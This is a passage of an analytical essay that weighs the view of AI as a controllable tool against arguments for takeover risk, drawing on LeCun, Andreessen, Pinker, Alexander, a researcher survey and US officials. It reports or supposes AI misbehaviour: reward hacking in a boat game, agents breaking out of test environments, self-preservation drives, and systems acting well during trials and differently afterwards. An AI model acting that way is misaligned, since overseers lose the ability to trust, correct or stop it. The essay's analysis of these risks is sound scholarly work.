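LeCun's other claim is that mistakes are survivable. He acknowledged in 2019 that early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts. Two de Havilland Comets, the first model of jet airliner, broke up in mid-air in early 1954, and investigators learned from the wreckage how metal fatigue had destroyed them. Aviation became safe partly because engineers could study its disasters afterwards. Nobody could do that after a successful AI takeover, so the analogy holds only if the first serious failures are small.

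LeCun expects AI to progress gradually. In Seoul he said that it advances step by step in many separate fields, so an AI with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity. He called a takeover science fiction and said that current AI isn't smart enough to control people. He added that today's language models can be fine-tuned not to give dangerous answers. He usually trusts fine-tuning less than this. He had told Manyika that it covers common questions but leaves a long tail of unusual ones, and a dangerous request may well be unusual.

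If AI systems improve slowly, people will see weak versions of each problem first and can correct them, as LeCun's whole account of safety requires. He predicts that progress will be gradual, but he gives less support for this than for anything else in his case. He says that AI still needs several conceptual breakthroughs, that these come from an open scientific community over five to thirty years, and that no team of ten people working in secret will find them. These claims all describe research by humans, and believers in an intelligence explosion expect the pace to change once machines do the research.

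LeCun partly agrees with proponents of the intelligence explosion about what AI will be able to do. He told Manyika that AI systems will work as "a staff of diligent research assistants" and may be better than us at scientific research. Manyika asked whether we should then "hire" the best of them, give them direction and get out of the way. LeCun said we should only if we think we already have all the main ideas, and he doesn't think we do. This is a reason to doubt that today's systems will cause runaway progress in AI research, but it doesn't address what will happen once somebody finds the missing ideas. Tireless assistants that are better at research than we are ought to find the next ideas faster, unless the need for experiments or computing power slows them down. LeCun could argue that these constraints would slow them down, but he doesn't in the conversation with Manyika.

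LeCun is sure that people will stay in charge of AI systems smarter than they are, just as a professor can supervise a student cleverer than herself. He notes one difference himself, that a professor supervises a student in order to make the student autonomous eventually. Another difference is that the professor's authority rests on a university, on laws and on the student's wish for a degree. With an AI system, the designer has to supply all of that, so the question is again whether the system's objectives are right.

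In the autumn of 2026 he told Forlini that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The "zero concerns" in her headline referred to a recent series of incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments, which he blames on bad engineering by the companies. In May he had told Axios, for *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), that warnings of extinction were wrong and also "extremely destructive", because some teenagers had become depressed after reading them. He wants rules for particular uses of AI, such as medicine and transport, under the laws that already govern those fields, but not for the technology itself.

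LeCun was more careful about timing at Sciences Po, where he called large-scale cyberattacks and AI-run bioterrorism unrealistic in the short term and ruled out superior intelligence only for the next three years. A safety advocate who expects it in ten years could agree with all of this and still want to start work now, because research on objectives may also take a decade. LeCun would answer that people can't make a technology safe before it exists, just as they couldn't have made the turbojet safe before it was invented.

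## What does it mean to call AI a controllable tool?

LeCun's confidence rests largely on safeguards that engineers have yet to build. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is confident because he thinks AI is a program that people own and control, and that a program is not the sort of thing that could want to kill anyone. If he is right, nobody needs to study AI takeover, however capable the machines become.

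This is the tool view in its simplest form. Several scholars who have no interest in speeding AI up hold more careful versions of it. It combines three claims:

1. AI has no inner wants.
2. AI does only what people tell it to do.
3. People can always stop it.

Andreessen argues for the first claim and mostly takes the other two for granted, but the first could be true even if the others are false.

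### A category error?

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen called AI "a computer program like any other", which takes input, processes it and generates output. The essay came out on 6 June 2023, a week after hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) quotes Andreessen calling the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". A category error is a mistake about what kind of thing something is, such as asking how much the number seven weighs. Andreessen thought AI no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He argued that animals fight because billions of years of evolution prepared them to, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own, use and control.

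That is a stronger charge than LeCun makes. LeCun thinks a takeover is extremely unlikely, but if the idea of a takeover is a category error, it makes no sense to give it a probability or to spend any money preventing it.

The charge depends on the word "decide". Even if only living things can decide anything, a chess program can still take your queen. Somebody who worries about AI takeover can drop the word and ask what the program will do. Calling AI "mathematics and code" doesn't answer that question, because the description fits everything that runs on a computer, including programs that have caused harm.

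In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a small program that copied itself from one computer to another and was meant to spread quietly. The program checked whether each computer was already running a copy, but Morris worried that administrators would defeat it by faking a "yes", so he had it install itself anyway one time in seven. This was far too often, and copies piled up until the machines became unusable. By a common estimate, the worm hit about a tenth of the computers then on the internet. Morris asked a friend to send out instructions for stopping it, but the network was so clogged that the message reached few people in time.

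Nobody thinks the worm wanted anything. It followed its code exactly, but it did something its author hadn't intended, and he couldn't stop it once it was released. Other familiar things combine the three properties differently.

| | Has no wants | Does only what its makers intended | People can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Landmine | Yes | Yes | Not once the army that laid it has left |
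| Morris's worm | Yes | No | Not in time |
| Guard dog | No | No | Usually |

People can also control something that has plenty of wants, as they do with a guard dog.

### No inner wants

The first claim may well be correct. Nobody has shown that a present-day AI system feels desire. But safety advocates' argument from instrumental convergence requires only that the system selects actions by how well they serve a goal.

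In *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, Drew Clark describes a conversation with ChatGPT in which the chatbot kept ending its answers with teasers, and he asked it why it wanted to go on talking. It replied that "want" was a figure of speech, but that there was "optimization pressure" behind its conversational tactics. A chatbot's account of itself is poor evidence about how it works, but the explanation is plausible, because a company that trains a model partly on whether users come back will get a model that encourages them to, whether or not the model wants anything.

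Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who published a book in 2025 on why superintelligence would kill everyone, say that whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win is just a question of how you define the word. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that whether an AI wants something matters for predicting what it will do, and accuses the two of quietly retreating from a claim about malign intentions to a claim that intentions are irrelevant.

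The objection has some force, and Andreessen could fairly cite the chess program Stockfish in support. Stockfish defends its king but does nothing to stop you closing the program in the middle of a game, so pursuing a goal inside a game does not automatically produce self-protection outside it. But Stockfish doesn't resist because its calculations cover only the board. A system whose calculations also covered its own computer and the people near it would not have that limitation. Whether a system protects itself seems to depend on how much of the world it can model and act on, rather than on whether it is conscious.

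### Only what people tell it to do

The second claim could mean either that a program executes its code or that it does what its makers intended. Every program, including the worm, executes its code, but a great deal of software doesn't do what its makers intended.

The gap is wider in modern AI because nobody writes the instructions. Engineers choose a measure of success, and training adjusts billions of numbers until the system scores well on it. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. They assumed a high score would mean a good race. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20% higher than human players.

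Even if an AI system obeys perfectly, it still matters whom it obeys. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, July 2026) dismisses AI takeover as a science fiction trope but grants that someone could use AI to design a deadly new virus. It answers that others could use the same AI to design vaccines. It suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" in the apocalyptic argument, which it says makes the argument sound much more plausible.

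It does sound more plausible, and AI may well help with asteroids and crop failures, but the same technology could produce both outcomes, as nuclear physics has given us both power stations and bombs. The vaccine argument also requires the defenders to be quick, which is hard when a virus spreads by itself and a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to have the injection. The essay supports testing and government approval for the most powerful systems, presumably for this kind of reason, so its confidence that AI will remain a tool doesn't extend to AI being harmless.

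### People can always stop it

To stop a program, somebody has to notice the problem, reach every machine it is running on and be willing to give up whatever it was doing for them. Morris noticed the problem but couldn't reach the machines. Giving up the program may be harder for a hospital that has rebuilt its wards around an AI system, or for a company that earns a billion dollars a month from one.

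Andreessen's assurance that people will always control AI relies on their owning it. But owning something gives you the right to turn it off, not necessarily the ability. He also wants open-source AI to "freely proliferate", and once thousands of people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it. That policy might be good for other reasons, such as preventing a few companies from dominating the industry, but it is hard to reconcile with his assurance unless "people" means anyone who has a copy.

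Another defence of the third claim is that being clever doesn't help as much as intellectuals imagine. The political writer Richard Hanania has argued that intelligence brings diminishing returns, and *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* contains the email discussion he then had with the psychologist Steven Pinker. Returns certainly diminish in some activities. A genius can't beat a competent ten-year-old at noughts and crosses. But the argument addresses only the fear that a machine will outwit us, and people can lose control of something without being outwitted, as they did with the worm, which was only a few thousand lines of code and had no intelligence.

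### Tools that answer and agents that act

Andreessen's description of a program that takes input and generates output fits a calculator better than it fits what AI companies now sell. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew the relevant distinction, between tools and agents, in a May 2012 post about why he wouldn't recommend donations to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. One of his objections was that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent, when it could be a tool.

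Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out the best route and shows it to you but doesn't drive the car. In his description, agents and tools both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows the user what the action is, what would probably happen along the way and what the alternatives are. Karnofsky thought that even an extremely intelligent AI could work as a tool, and that people would then need much less of the theory of safe agents that the institute was trying to develop.

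Yudkowsky replied a month later, arguing in part that a driver can check a route at a glance but couldn't check a plan from something far more intelligent than she is. She would have to trust the plan or ignore it, and if she trusted it, she would become the part of the system that carries it out.

The more influential reply came in 2016 from Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Branwen accepted that tools might be safer but argued that people wouldn't stick to them. The first reason is commercial. Suppose a job takes 1,000 steps, an AI needs one second for each, and a person takes 30 seconds to approve each one. An agent that needs no approval finishes in about 17 minutes, while a tool that waits for approval at every step takes more than eight and a half hours. Customers will pay for the agent, and a firm that insists on approving every step will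 lose to one that doesn't.

Branwen's second reason, a technical one, is that a system that can act can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations to spend more time on, so it will learn more than a system that waits for questions. If so, the agent will end up more intelligent than the tool.

Karnofsky's description fitted the first version of ChatGPT, which only answered questions, but Branwen's forecast fits what happened next. The change turned out to be small. A developer connects a language model to ordinary software that runs whatever commands the model writes, feeds back the results and prompts it for the next command. Each pass through the loop consists of input, processing and output, exactly as Andreessen describes, but the whole loop can write a program, test it, send emails and spend money without anyone watching most of the steps.

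A defender of the tool view can reply that an agent is still a tool, just one with more permissions, and that people grant those permissions. This is right, and probably the best form of the view. But it makes the third claim a policy that someone has to maintain despite the commercial pressure Branwen described, rather than a fact about computers.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defended the tool view as a policy in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They are not accelerationists, and are best known for a book about AI products that don't work. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They use it to mean that people can and should remain in control of AI, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor a technical breakthrough.

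Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is that they expect AI to spread gradually, as people and organizations adapt to it, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it, and both from the adoption of those products, which is usually slowest. Factory owners who first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The gains came decades later, after they had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around that. Bad experiences also make hospitals cautious. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a program meant to predict sepsis, and it missed two thirds of the cases when independent researchers tested it.

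The other part concerns control. Arguments for AI takeover tend to claim that intelligence leads to power, and power to loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can prevent the first step. Intelligence is the ability to solve problems, while power is the ability to change the world, which a system gets largely from the accounts, money and equipment that people connect it to. An organisation can therefore use a very capable system and still limit what it can access. Engineers already have ways to do this, such as giving each program the fewest permissions it needs, keeping logs for auditors and installing circuit breakers that halt a process when it behaves oddly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human jobs to consist of this sort of supervision.

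They apply the same reasoning to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns the world into paperclips because somebody told it to make as many as possible. They argue that a system that took instructions so literally would botch much smaller jobs first, so nobody would give it control of a factory or anything larger.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much better than Andreessen's because it explains how people would keep control, while Andreessen deduces control from what AI is made of. One weak point is its assumption that a system which behaves well in small jobs will behave well when promoted to large ones. A sufficiently capable system might recognise a trial and behave differently afterwards, as some employees do when their probation ends. A good trial record is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably treat this as an engineering problem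 for researchers to work on.

The argument about speed is about hospitals and factories. An AI company can use its own systems as soon as they work, without waiting for anyone else to adopt them, and the research that would drive an intelligence explosion happens inside these companies. The agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing.

### Michael Jordan and the charge of science fiction

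Michael I. Jordan, a Berkeley professor and machine learning pioneer who now works in Paris, told Libération in a 4 October interview, *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), that "superintelligence" is a term from science fiction. He doesn't mind people discussing it as science fiction, but thinks it is very harmful as the dominant way of talking about AI. He has complained since 2019 that even the term "artificial intelligence" would lead to hysteria, and he prefers to study AI as an economic and social phenomenon.

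Cerf asked why Geoffrey Hinton disagrees. According to Jordan, Hinton argues that we have worked out how the brain learns, so we can reproduce it in silicon, make as many copies as we like and combine what they all learn, which leads to exponential growth and then superintelligence. Jordan said that none of these steps is credible. He is surely entitled to doubt that we know how the brain learns and that superintelligence will follow, but combining what many copies learn is already routine. Companies train large models by running many copies at once on different data and merging what each has learned, which people can't do with their brains.

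Jordan blames the summer's incidents mainly on bad engineering. He said that chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how bad things could get, and that OpenAI had run "rather stupid experiments" in which it encouraged agents to do as they liked. Engineers do set off explosions on purpose, to learn how far apart to put tanks, but they do it at remote test sites. By this analogy, OpenAI's mistake was failing to isolate its experiments.

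I̶f Jordan is right about the engineering, the tool view offers less comfort than he suggests.

Chemical plants are safe because the industry accepted strict discipline, often after people had died. Jordan thinks that the leading AI companies lack this discipline and that their calls for regulation are "theater". Someone with this view has good reason to think AI could be controlled, but not that it is now. Jordan is also not a booster, because he doubts that an AI shopping assistant justifies the money companies are spending.

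Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, shows that someone can call AI a tool without thinking little of its abilities. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, a September 2026 interview, Yascha Mounk noted that Kaplan has suggested we may already have something like AGI. Kaplan wouldn't rule out that AI could wipe out humanity, but he ranked that possibility with an alien landing and said the fear comes mainly from films. Many people did get the idea from films, but that doesn't settle whether it will happen. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before the first ones were built.

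### Pinker and Alexander

The longest recent argument over the tool view is between Pinker and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Pinker criticised stories of AI doom in a 2018 book. In September 2026, Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in an open letter, Alexander answered with his own on 6 October, and Pinker replied at length on 23 November.

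One of Pinker's two main arguments is that fear of takeover confuses intelligence with a will to power. He has made this argument for years, and LeCun shares it. Pinker once mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained that this line ignores instrumental convergence. They had a point, for the same reason that LeCun's version of the argument falls short.

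Pinker's other argument is that no technologically sophisticated society would invent a paperclip maximiser and give it power. In a passage that ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* excerpts, he wrote that a system that pursued one goal and was oblivious to all others would be "artificially stupid". That is partly a matter of definition. If "intelligent" includes having sensible goals, then a maximiser isn't intelligent, but it could still be extremely good at getting paperclips. His claim that no society would empower such a system is a prediction about companies. According to the Chinese technology site ITHome, he admitted in his September letter that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and hadn't expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. That admission weakens his argument, which relies on the good sense of the people building AI.

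Alexander begins with a different claim of Pinker's, that intelligence isn't a single quantity you can extrapolate from mice to people to superintelligence. Pinker holds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is obviously more intelligent than GPT-3. In 2022 critics pointed out that models couldn't say how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to two. Pinker doubted that bigger models would fix this kind of failure, but GPT-4 did. Alexander also cites research which found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. He compares Pinker's argument to a 2017 joke paper on why machines could never be larger than humans, which reasons that "large" might mean tall, heavy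 or wide, even though a cruise ship is larger than a person in every sense.

Alexander comfortably wins this part of the argument. But it is about whether machines will surpass us, and someone who sees AI as a tool can concede that they will, as Kaplan nearly does. Alexander comes closer to addressing the tool view when he observes in passing that the models which are best at translation and poetry are also better at "agency, executive function, and long time horizons". If so, a company that wants a brilliant tool will end up with a model that would also make a good agent, even if it never planned to build one, though it would still have to connect the model to something before it could act as one.

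The second half of Pinker's argument, about observation and experiment, is stronger. However clever a machine is, it can't deduce the result of an experiment that nobody has run. Having to run experiments would slow it down in medicine or physics, but we can infer little from that about whether people could stop it.

Pinker's November reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), opens with the ending of "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander co-wrote. In it, the AI fills the prairies with factories, finds the remaining humans an impediment and kills them with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker notes that 2027 was only about six weeks away and that "AI 2027" had given it as the most likely year. But that was the most likely year for AGI to arrive, and the passage he quotes puts the killing three years later. The AI in the passage kills people because they are in the way, not from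 a lust for domination, so Pinker's older argument about the will to power doesn't apply to it.

Pinker and Alexander agree on more than their tone suggests. ITHome reports that Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight and human control. His support for oversight implies that he doesn't think people can automatically stop AI agents. Alexander also wants more safety research, along with an international agreement to slow AI down, because he puts the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. Pinker thinks the risk is far smaller and that talk of doom distracts from safety engineering.

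### What AI researchers believe

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked AI researchers directly about the tool view. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale of 1 to 5, read a short passage about AI and then rated the statements again.

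Field found two clusters of belief. In the first, "AI as a controllable tool", people tended to think that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. In the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", people tended to expect drives for self-preservation to emerge and to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. People who held the first set of beliefs also tended to want AGI sooner.

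These are clusters of answers, and they don't sort the researchers into two camps. Field linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. At least a fifth of the researchers must have agreed both that people overstate the catastrophic risks and that technical researchers should be concerned about them, since 43% agreed with the first statement and 77% with the second.

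Field also asked how well the respondents knew four ideas from AI safety. One was scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Another was coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if we were wiser and better informed.

| Concept | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it | Knew it fairly well or well |
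|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

The paper's abstract misreports the third row, stating that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The 21% is the share who knew the concept at least fairly well.

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. This fits the finding that 15% of people familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety, so the concern may have come first. People can also understand an idea without knowing its name. Of these researchers, 43% hardly knew the term "empirical risk minimisation", which describes what most of them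 do whenever they train a model, and 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, although most didn't know the name of the argument for it. When Field gave people the arguments to read, they barely changed their minds. A five-minute passage can teach only so much, but one would expect it to have some effect if ignorance were the main obstacle.

The sample is the bigger problem. Nine in ten people ignored the email, and those who replied may have been unusually interested in the subject or unusually annoyed by it. Only 87 reached the final third of the survey. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in which Field took part. There were probably only seven of them, because all nine averages for that group are multiples of one seventh, rounded to two decimal places. By the same arithmetic, the industry group probably had fourteen people. Everyone also answered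 before February 2025, when AI agents were much less capable and much less common than they are now.

With that warning, the group averages suggest that researchers separate the claims that Andreessen treats as one. Respondents in industry were the most likely to agree that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, averaging 3.50 out of 5, compared with 3.09 for academics. Yet they were slightly less confident than academics that we can always turn AIs off, at 2.71 compared with 2.93. Safety researchers disagreed only mildly that AIs will lack goals, averaging 2.57, but they averaged 1.29 on whether we can always turn AIs off, close to the lowest possible score.

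## What have tech-right officials said about superintelligence?

Since January 2025, people who talk about AI much as Andreessen does have run AI policy in the United States. At first they spoke of opportunity and hardly mentioned superintelligence. In August 2025 two of them said events had refuted the idea that superintelligence was near. A year later the White House put "Super Intelligence" in the name of an agreement with the AI companies, although the president still opposed binding rules.

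### Opportunity before safety

On 11 February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). The summit series had begun in Britain in 2023 with a meeting on AI safety. Vance promised that American AI would remain the world's gold standard and stay free of ideological bias, and he warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also promised jobs, saying that AI "will never replace human beings" and that industry leaders who talk about replacing workers miss the point.

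Taken literally, this means that machines will never do everything people can do. But Vance gave no argument for it, and he was talking about employment, so it was probably a promise to workers rather than a forecast about machines. He also didn't dismiss safety altogether. His best-known line was that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025), but he also said, in a caveat that people tend to forget, that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*).

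Three months later Vance sounded less sure. He told Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, that he had read "AI 2027", the scenario that Pinker later attacked. Douthat asked whether the government would be able to pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance didn't reject the question, as someone who thought a takeover was a category error would have. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

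Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said at the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI (Axios, 2025). According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, he also told the Security Council that existential risk was an "ideological fixation", as were social equity and climate "catastrophism".

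In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (February 2026) again rejected global governance, because he thinks AI rules should serve the needs of particular people and must therefore be local. Like LeCun, he would rather update the existing rules for each use and industry than write new ones for AI as such.

Kratsios's two positions don't depend on each other. A person could fear superintelligence and still think the United Nations would handle it badly. Calling existential risk a fixation criticizes the people who worry about it without giving them a reason to think they are wrong. The argument for local rules also assumes that the harm stays local, which is reasonable for software that reads X-rays in one country's hospitals, but much less so for an engineered virus or a program that copies itself across borders.

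### The AI Action Plan

The White House released its main policy statement, the AI Action Plan, on 23 July 2025 at an event that the All-In podcast co-hosted. The podcast's hosts are four technology investors, one of whom, David Sacks, was then the president's AI and crypto "czar". The plan is 28 pages long and contains more than 90 policy actions, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. A copy that Ernest Chiang put online shows that Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio signed the introduction, which cites Vance's Paris speech in a footnote.

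The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a quotation from Trump, who calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". But the White House does not base its case for the plan on AGI or superintelligence. It writes of "frontier" models, meaning the most capable at any time, and compares what they might bring to an industrial revolution and a renaissance.

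The plan is more cautious than the speeches. In it, the White House concedes that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict, and recommends research on interpreting and controlling such systems. It also recommends that the government test frontier models for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The plan treats unpredictable behaviour mainly as an obstacle to using AI where lives are at stake, such as in defence, and not as a possible route to AI takeover. Still, an official who was certain that AI does only what people tell it to do would have no reason to fund research on controlling it.

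Some of this caution may come from the main drafter, Dean Ball, who was then a senior adviser in Kratsios's office and has since joined OpenAI. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #195*, attributes OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture from autumn 2026, to Ball. Ball asks his audience to imagine a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can. If human involvement only slows the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to give up control. Once this happens everywhere, he argues, people lose their primacy over the economy and perhaps over politics, even though no machine has seized power.

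Ball opposes that outcome, and he thinks many people in the industry silently accept it. His views may have changed since he worked at the White House, where he also had to satisfy his superiors. Still, his lecture is a reason not to read a government document as a statement of one person's beliefs. Three officials signed the plan, and Ball, who helped write it, takes the end of human control more seriously than they did in public.

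The plan is titled *Winning the Race*, and officials in 2025 mostly described winning as gaining market share, whereas believers in an intelligence explosion think whoever builds superintelligence first may gain a lead that nobody can close. CSIS notes that an executive order of the same month aimed to get other countries to adopt American technology and standards, and that Kratsios offered to help partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on American infrastructure. A government could want the same for aircraft or telephone networks, so officials could want to win this race without believing in superintelligence.

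### The "Goldilocks" post

Sacks made the fullest argument on 9 August 2025, in a roughly 600-word post on X. OpenAI had released GPT-5 two days earlier, and many people had found it disappointing. The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the whole post on his blog, Marginal Revolution, under the title *David Sacks is correct*.

"The Doomer narratives were wrong," Sacks began. He said they had assumed a rapid take-off to AGI, in which the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave the others in the dust and soon become a godlike superintelligence. He thought the opposite was happening, and he offered three observations:

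- the leading models were clustering around similar scores on tests;
- companies kept overtaking one another with each new version, which should be impossible if one of them had achieved a rapid take-off;
- models were specialising, some in coding or mathematics and others in personality, and no single model was becoming all-knowing.

Sacks called the result a "Goldilocks" situation. Five American companies were competing hard, which he thought was good for the country and prevented any one of them from controlling everything. Open-source models offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. He expected many specialised applications rather than one superintelligence that captured all the value. He wrote that models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function", and that people had to give them context, prompt them and check the output again and again. He concluded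 that predictions of mass unemployment were as overhyped as AGI itself.

Sacks hedged more than his opening suggests, acknowledging twice that the situation could change, once because the race was so dynamic and once because the market might shrink to a few companies when the investment boom ended. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* added that early leaders in technology can lose to a company that doesn't exist yet, as the first search engines lost to Google. Cowen, who liked GPT-5, agreed with Sacks that the model did not support the more extreme scenarios, whether destructive or utopian.

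One part of the reasoning is valid. If a company had achieved a rapid take-off, its rivals could not have kept overtaking it. AI companies did keep overtaking one another, so none had achieved a rapid take-off by August 2025. But hardly anyone claimed that one had, since people still did most AI research that summer. "AI 2027" had predicted that the acceleration would come later.

A close race does not imply slow progress either. Suppose two companies each release a model every four months that is twice as capable as their previous one, and they take turns, so a new model comes out every two months. Each release is then 2^(2/4), or about 1.4, times as capable as the rival's latest. Over three years the lead changes hands 18 times and the two companies stay close on every test, but both end up with models 2^9, or 512, times as capable as those they started with.

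The companies were close in capability in 2025, which made it less likely that the first to automate its research would leave everyone else behind. This also makes the older picture of a single machine outgrowing the world from somebody's basement look less plausible. But a small lead in time would become a large lead in capability if progress sped up. If capability doubled every two weeks, a company eight weeks behind would be four doublings behind, and its rival's model would be 16 times as capable as its own. A real take-off would therefore probably separate the companies unless they were almost exactly level.

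How much the observation should change anyone's mind depends on what believers in a take-off expected to see beforehand. Suppose someone thinks a take-off is 50% likely. She gives the leading models an 80% chance of still being bunched together two years before a take-off, and a 95% chance of being bunched together now if none is coming. Seeing them bunched together should lower her estimate to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.95), or about 46%. Other numbers would give a different result, but the evidence can't be decisive if both sides expected roughly the same thing at that stage.

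Sacks's remark about objective functions has a similar problem. He was right that people gave the models their tasks, but Stuart Russell's coffee robot was also given its goal. A system can resist being switched off as long as it can work out intermediate steps for itself, and companies were already training their agents to do that.

Sacks also quoted Balaji Srinivasan, an investor, who expected a balance of power between various "human/AI fusions" rather than one dominant AGI. Such a balance would guard against a takeover if each AI reliably served its own side. If several companies build systems that don't reliably follow instructions, competition gives little protection. It may make things worse, because a company that stops to fix the problem falls behind. Safety advocates have long argued that a close race is dangerous for this reason, so they and Sacks can draw opposite conclusions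 from the same cluster of models.

### "Effectively proven wrong"

Later that month Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, made the narrower claim on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". He gave no argument in the post but promised to explain separately.

Krishnan's claim is about when AGI will arrive, not whether it is possible or dangerous. GPT-5 was good evidence against forecasts of AGI that summer, but it could not disprove forecasts for 2027 or 2030. It was also a poor guide to the most that AI companies could do, because OpenAI had designed it to be cheap enough for hundreds of millions of users. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported that an unreleased model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

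Krishnan was right if "imminent" means within six months, but that would change few policies. If it means within ten years, he had not shown that he was right, and governments routinely plan power stations and submarines further ahead than that.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, reports in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Krishnan was annoyed when "AI 2027"'s lead author moved his forecast back. Marcus then argues that the United States had built its "entire national policy" around a fantasy of imminent AGI. That is hard to reconcile with the officials' position, since Sacks and Krishnan had publicly rejected the idea that AGI was imminent, and the Action Plan's case for dominance didn't depend on it. Marcus's complaint applies better to the investors who were paying for data centres than to the White House.

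### From "legitimate" worry to "panic"

Sacks was more careful before the Goldilocks post than he was in it. On All-In in May 2025, he said it was legitimate to worry about widespread job loss and about whether AI could develop into a superintelligence "that grows beyond our control". But he objected that people were hyping these concerns "to a level that there's simply no evidence for", and he suspected Anthropic of having an agenda. Freedom Bunker, a site that reposts articles from elsewhere, carries the remarks.

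This is a much weaker claim than Andreessen's. A legitimate worry has some chance of coming true, so the disagreement is over how large that chance is and what to do about it. Sacks has never given a number for that chance, so it is hard to tell whether he disagrees with safety advocates about the danger or only about their tone and politics.

He has been much clearer about the agenda. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it asks for rules because they will hurt its competitors more than itself. The accusation has some logic to it, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and safety tests over billions of dollars of revenue, and a start-up can't. Anthropic replies that the bills it has supported exempt smaller developers. Even if its motives are selfish, the danger it describes may be real, so the charge is a reason to check Anthropic's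 claims but doesn't refute them.

In the spring of 2026, Sacks stopped being czar and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* puts his departure in May, while Freedom Bunker (2026) puts it in March. March is more likely, because an All-In episode from the end of that month covered Trump's appointment of Sacks and Kratsios to lead the council, according to an automated summary by Synopstream. Sacks may have kept the old title for a few more weeks, which would explain the later date.

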